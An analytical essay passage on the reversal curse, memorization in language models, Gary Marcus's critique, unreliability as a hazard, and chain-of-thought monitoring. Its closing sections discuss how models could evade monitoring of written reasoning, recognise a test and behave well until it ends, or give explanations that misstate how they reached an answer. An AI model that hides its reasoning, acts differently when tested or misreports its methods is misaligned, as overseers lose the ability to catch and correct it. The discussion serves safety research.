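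A more recent experiment comes closer to one-way training. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) showed people a picture and asked them to choose which of two others went with it. Picture A went with B, and B went with a third picture, C. On some trials, A appeared as the wrong choice for B. Someone who had learned only the trained direction would find these trials no harder than the others, but people did worse on them, even when the picture to be matched disappeared a second before the choices appeared. They had apparently learned the reverse link, although the experiment never rewarded it and sometimes penalized it.

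Four pigeons in an earlier version of the experiment did not reverse the matches they had learned, and other researchers have seldom found this ability, called symmetry, in animals. One proposed reason is that a pigeon treats a picture it must respond to as different from the same picture offered as a choice. Wang and Sun gave much the same explanation for transformers, which may represent a person differently as the subject of a question and as its answer. In one kind of task, pigeons were more likely to show symmetry if they had also learned to match each picture to itself. Ma and colleagues did something somewhat similar when they added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to their training data. The parallel suggests that a learner can fail at reversal without being a mere store of text, though it doesn't prove that the causes are the same.

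People and models differ on the main point, since people show a good deal of transfer to the reverse direction and models show no detectable transfer. They also learn under different conditions. A person can look back and forth between two words or repeat them in either order, while a model in ordinary training only predicts what comes next.

A model that has to answer a long multiplication problem immediately is like a person doing it without paper. Failures are better evidence of memorization when the model can write out its steps, and the best models of 2026 do far better with written steps than those of 2023.

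### Marcus on symbols and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that comparing models with people misses the point. In a 2023 essay on the reversal curse, he wrote that he would not want a calculator to be slower and less accurate on 999.252 × 13.1 than on 100.000 × 13 just because a person would be. That is a fair standard for a computer, but a model's failure to meet it doesn't settle how the model produces its answers.

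Gary Marcus's explanation goes back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argues that a network can't reliably extend a general relationship beyond its training examples unless it has explicit variables, placeholders like the x and y in "if x is y's mother, then y is x's child". He compares the reversal curse to a counterexample in mathematics, such as the number 9, which refutes the claim that all odd numbers are prime even though 3, 5 and 7 fit it.

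But counterexamples refute general claims on both sides. The reversal curse refutes the idea that a model will learn any regularity that appears often enough in its training data. The transformers that McLeish and colleagues trained on 20-digit sums could add 100-digit numbers, which refutes the idea that neural networks can't extrapolate. Marcus could reply that they succeeded because the researchers had built in a representation of columns, which is the kind of structure he has been asking for. Wang and Sun's use of a single vector for each person might also count as such structure. The dispute is then more about how much structure designers need to supply than about whether networks can learn rules.

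Some researchers reject his standard. They argue that if a system falls short of a logical ideal but works just as well in practice, the ideal may be wrong. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about elegance, but it doesn't help if the failures cause practical problems, as Marcus and Sato both argue.

### Whether memorization means that danger is far off

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a 2025 response to Apple's puzzle experiments, Marcus argued that if models like Claude and o3 can't solve the Tower of Hanoi, their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "seem truly remote". Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and first-semester students solve it routinely. Marcus granted that many people also fail with eight disks, but he thought they fail for lack of memory, which can't explain the failure of a machine with gigabytes of it.

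Anyone who concludes from this that such models are not dangerous must also assume that a system with these failures can't become highly capable, and that only a generally capable system could do great harm.

The first assumption looks doubtful. Sato notes that GPT-5.2 could write complex fluid dynamics simulations but got 127 × 82 wrong. The model also said that three colors are needed to make connected points differ in a graph with five points and the connections 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3, when two are enough. A model can evidently be highly skilled and still make elementary errors, so the errors are a poor guide to how capable models can become.

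The best defense of Marcus's view is that even a complex program may resemble the training data more than it appears to. Kambhampati notes that models learn to code from GitHub, where the data is better than on the web in general. A model that can write a simulation may still fail in a situation unlike any in its training data. Marcus also expected language models to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least another decade. This defense preserves his claim about AGI but weakens the link between elementary failures and what models can do. If a model can make such errors and still write complex simulations, we can't infer from the errors which other abilities are out of reach.

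The second assumption is doubtful even if Kambhampati is right about retrieval. Many harmful acts use known methods, and a system that retrieves and adapts what people have written could help with those, though novel harms might well require more than retrieval and adaptation.

### Unreliability as a hazard

The same failures can support the opposite worry, that AI systems are dangerous because they are unreliable. Marcus wrote that he would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic, and doubted that anyone could achieve safety without reliability. In Sato's two hypothetical examples, an AI that trades on sophisticated financial theories might lose a fortune by getting 127 × 82 wrong, and one that manages a nuclear reactor might misread the status flag 11000 and open a door while the reactor is running.

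These errors are hard to guard against because they occur on short, ordinary inputs such as 11000, which nobody would suspect. Adversarial examples, which attackers design to fool a model, are usually unnatural, and people half expect models to fail on them. Good results on easy cases can also mislead. Marcus points out that someone who tests a model on a Tower of Hanoi with four disks might believe it has a general solution and only find out later that it doesn't.

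Rare errors matter more at scale. A system that errs once in 10,000 steps would seem almost perfect to anyone who tried it for an afternoon, but over a million steps it would make about 100 errors.

The strongest reply is that nobody needs to rely on the model alone. A calculator removes most arithmetic errors, though only if the model uses it when needed. For planning, Kambhampati recommends having a language model propose plans and separate software check them, send back criticism and approve only correct ones. This works well where such a checker exists, but he notes that nobody can write one for tasks such as improving an essay, and that in two studies from his group, models did worse when they checked their own work. Dziri and colleagues advised using transformers for tasks with few steps, or where an approximate answer is good enough, and suggested adding planning modules and ways to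 refine the output.

Unreliability could also give us some protection, since a model that fails at long tasks will fail at long harmful ones too. But that protection would not last, because developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce the error rate. Under the compounding formula, cutting it to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. A model that fails halfway through a harmful plan may also have already done damage.

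### Written steps and monitoring

If models have to write down most of their reasoning, people can read it. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly for this reason. They argue that many risks from AI agents, including hijacking and deception, arise because it is hard to see how the agents reach their decisions. An agent that had to write out every harmful plan would be much easier to catch.

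Some of the evidence is encouraging because it suggests that models depend on written steps, which people can read. Models that score above 90% with written steps can score below 10% without them. When He and colleagues erased the steps that reasoning models had written, the models lost most of their accuracy on competition mathematics. On this view, the weakness critics complain about is useful, and developers should be careful about removing it.

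However, this weakness depends on which facts are being combined. GPT-4o combined two facts internally more than 80% of the time when a country linked them. Balesni and colleagues warn that their experiments on invented facts alone could have led people to think that models can't combine facts internally, and so to trust monitoring too much. A harmful decision may also need little reasoning. For example, recognizing a test and behaving well until it ends might take only a couple of steps, though none of these experiments measured that.

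A model's written reasoning may not show how it got its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used another method. Marcus cites work by Kambhampati in which the written reasoning looked correct but the final answer was wrong. The case for monitoring written reasoning is strongest when the model can't solve the task without it, because some of the computation then has to happen in the written steps.

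Better training could also remove the need for written steps. Deng and colleagues' implicit chain of thought is designed to do this. Wang and Sun report that their repair for the reversal curse also let a model chain many stored facts together without writing anything, and that the model beat leading language models that reasoned at length. Such methods could make models cheaper to run and perhaps more reliable at arithmetic, but also harder to oversee, because developers would see less of how the models reach their answers.

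Balesni and colleagues conclude that two-hop questions are too simple to show how well monitoring works. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by having AI agents attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their written reasoning and tries to catch them.
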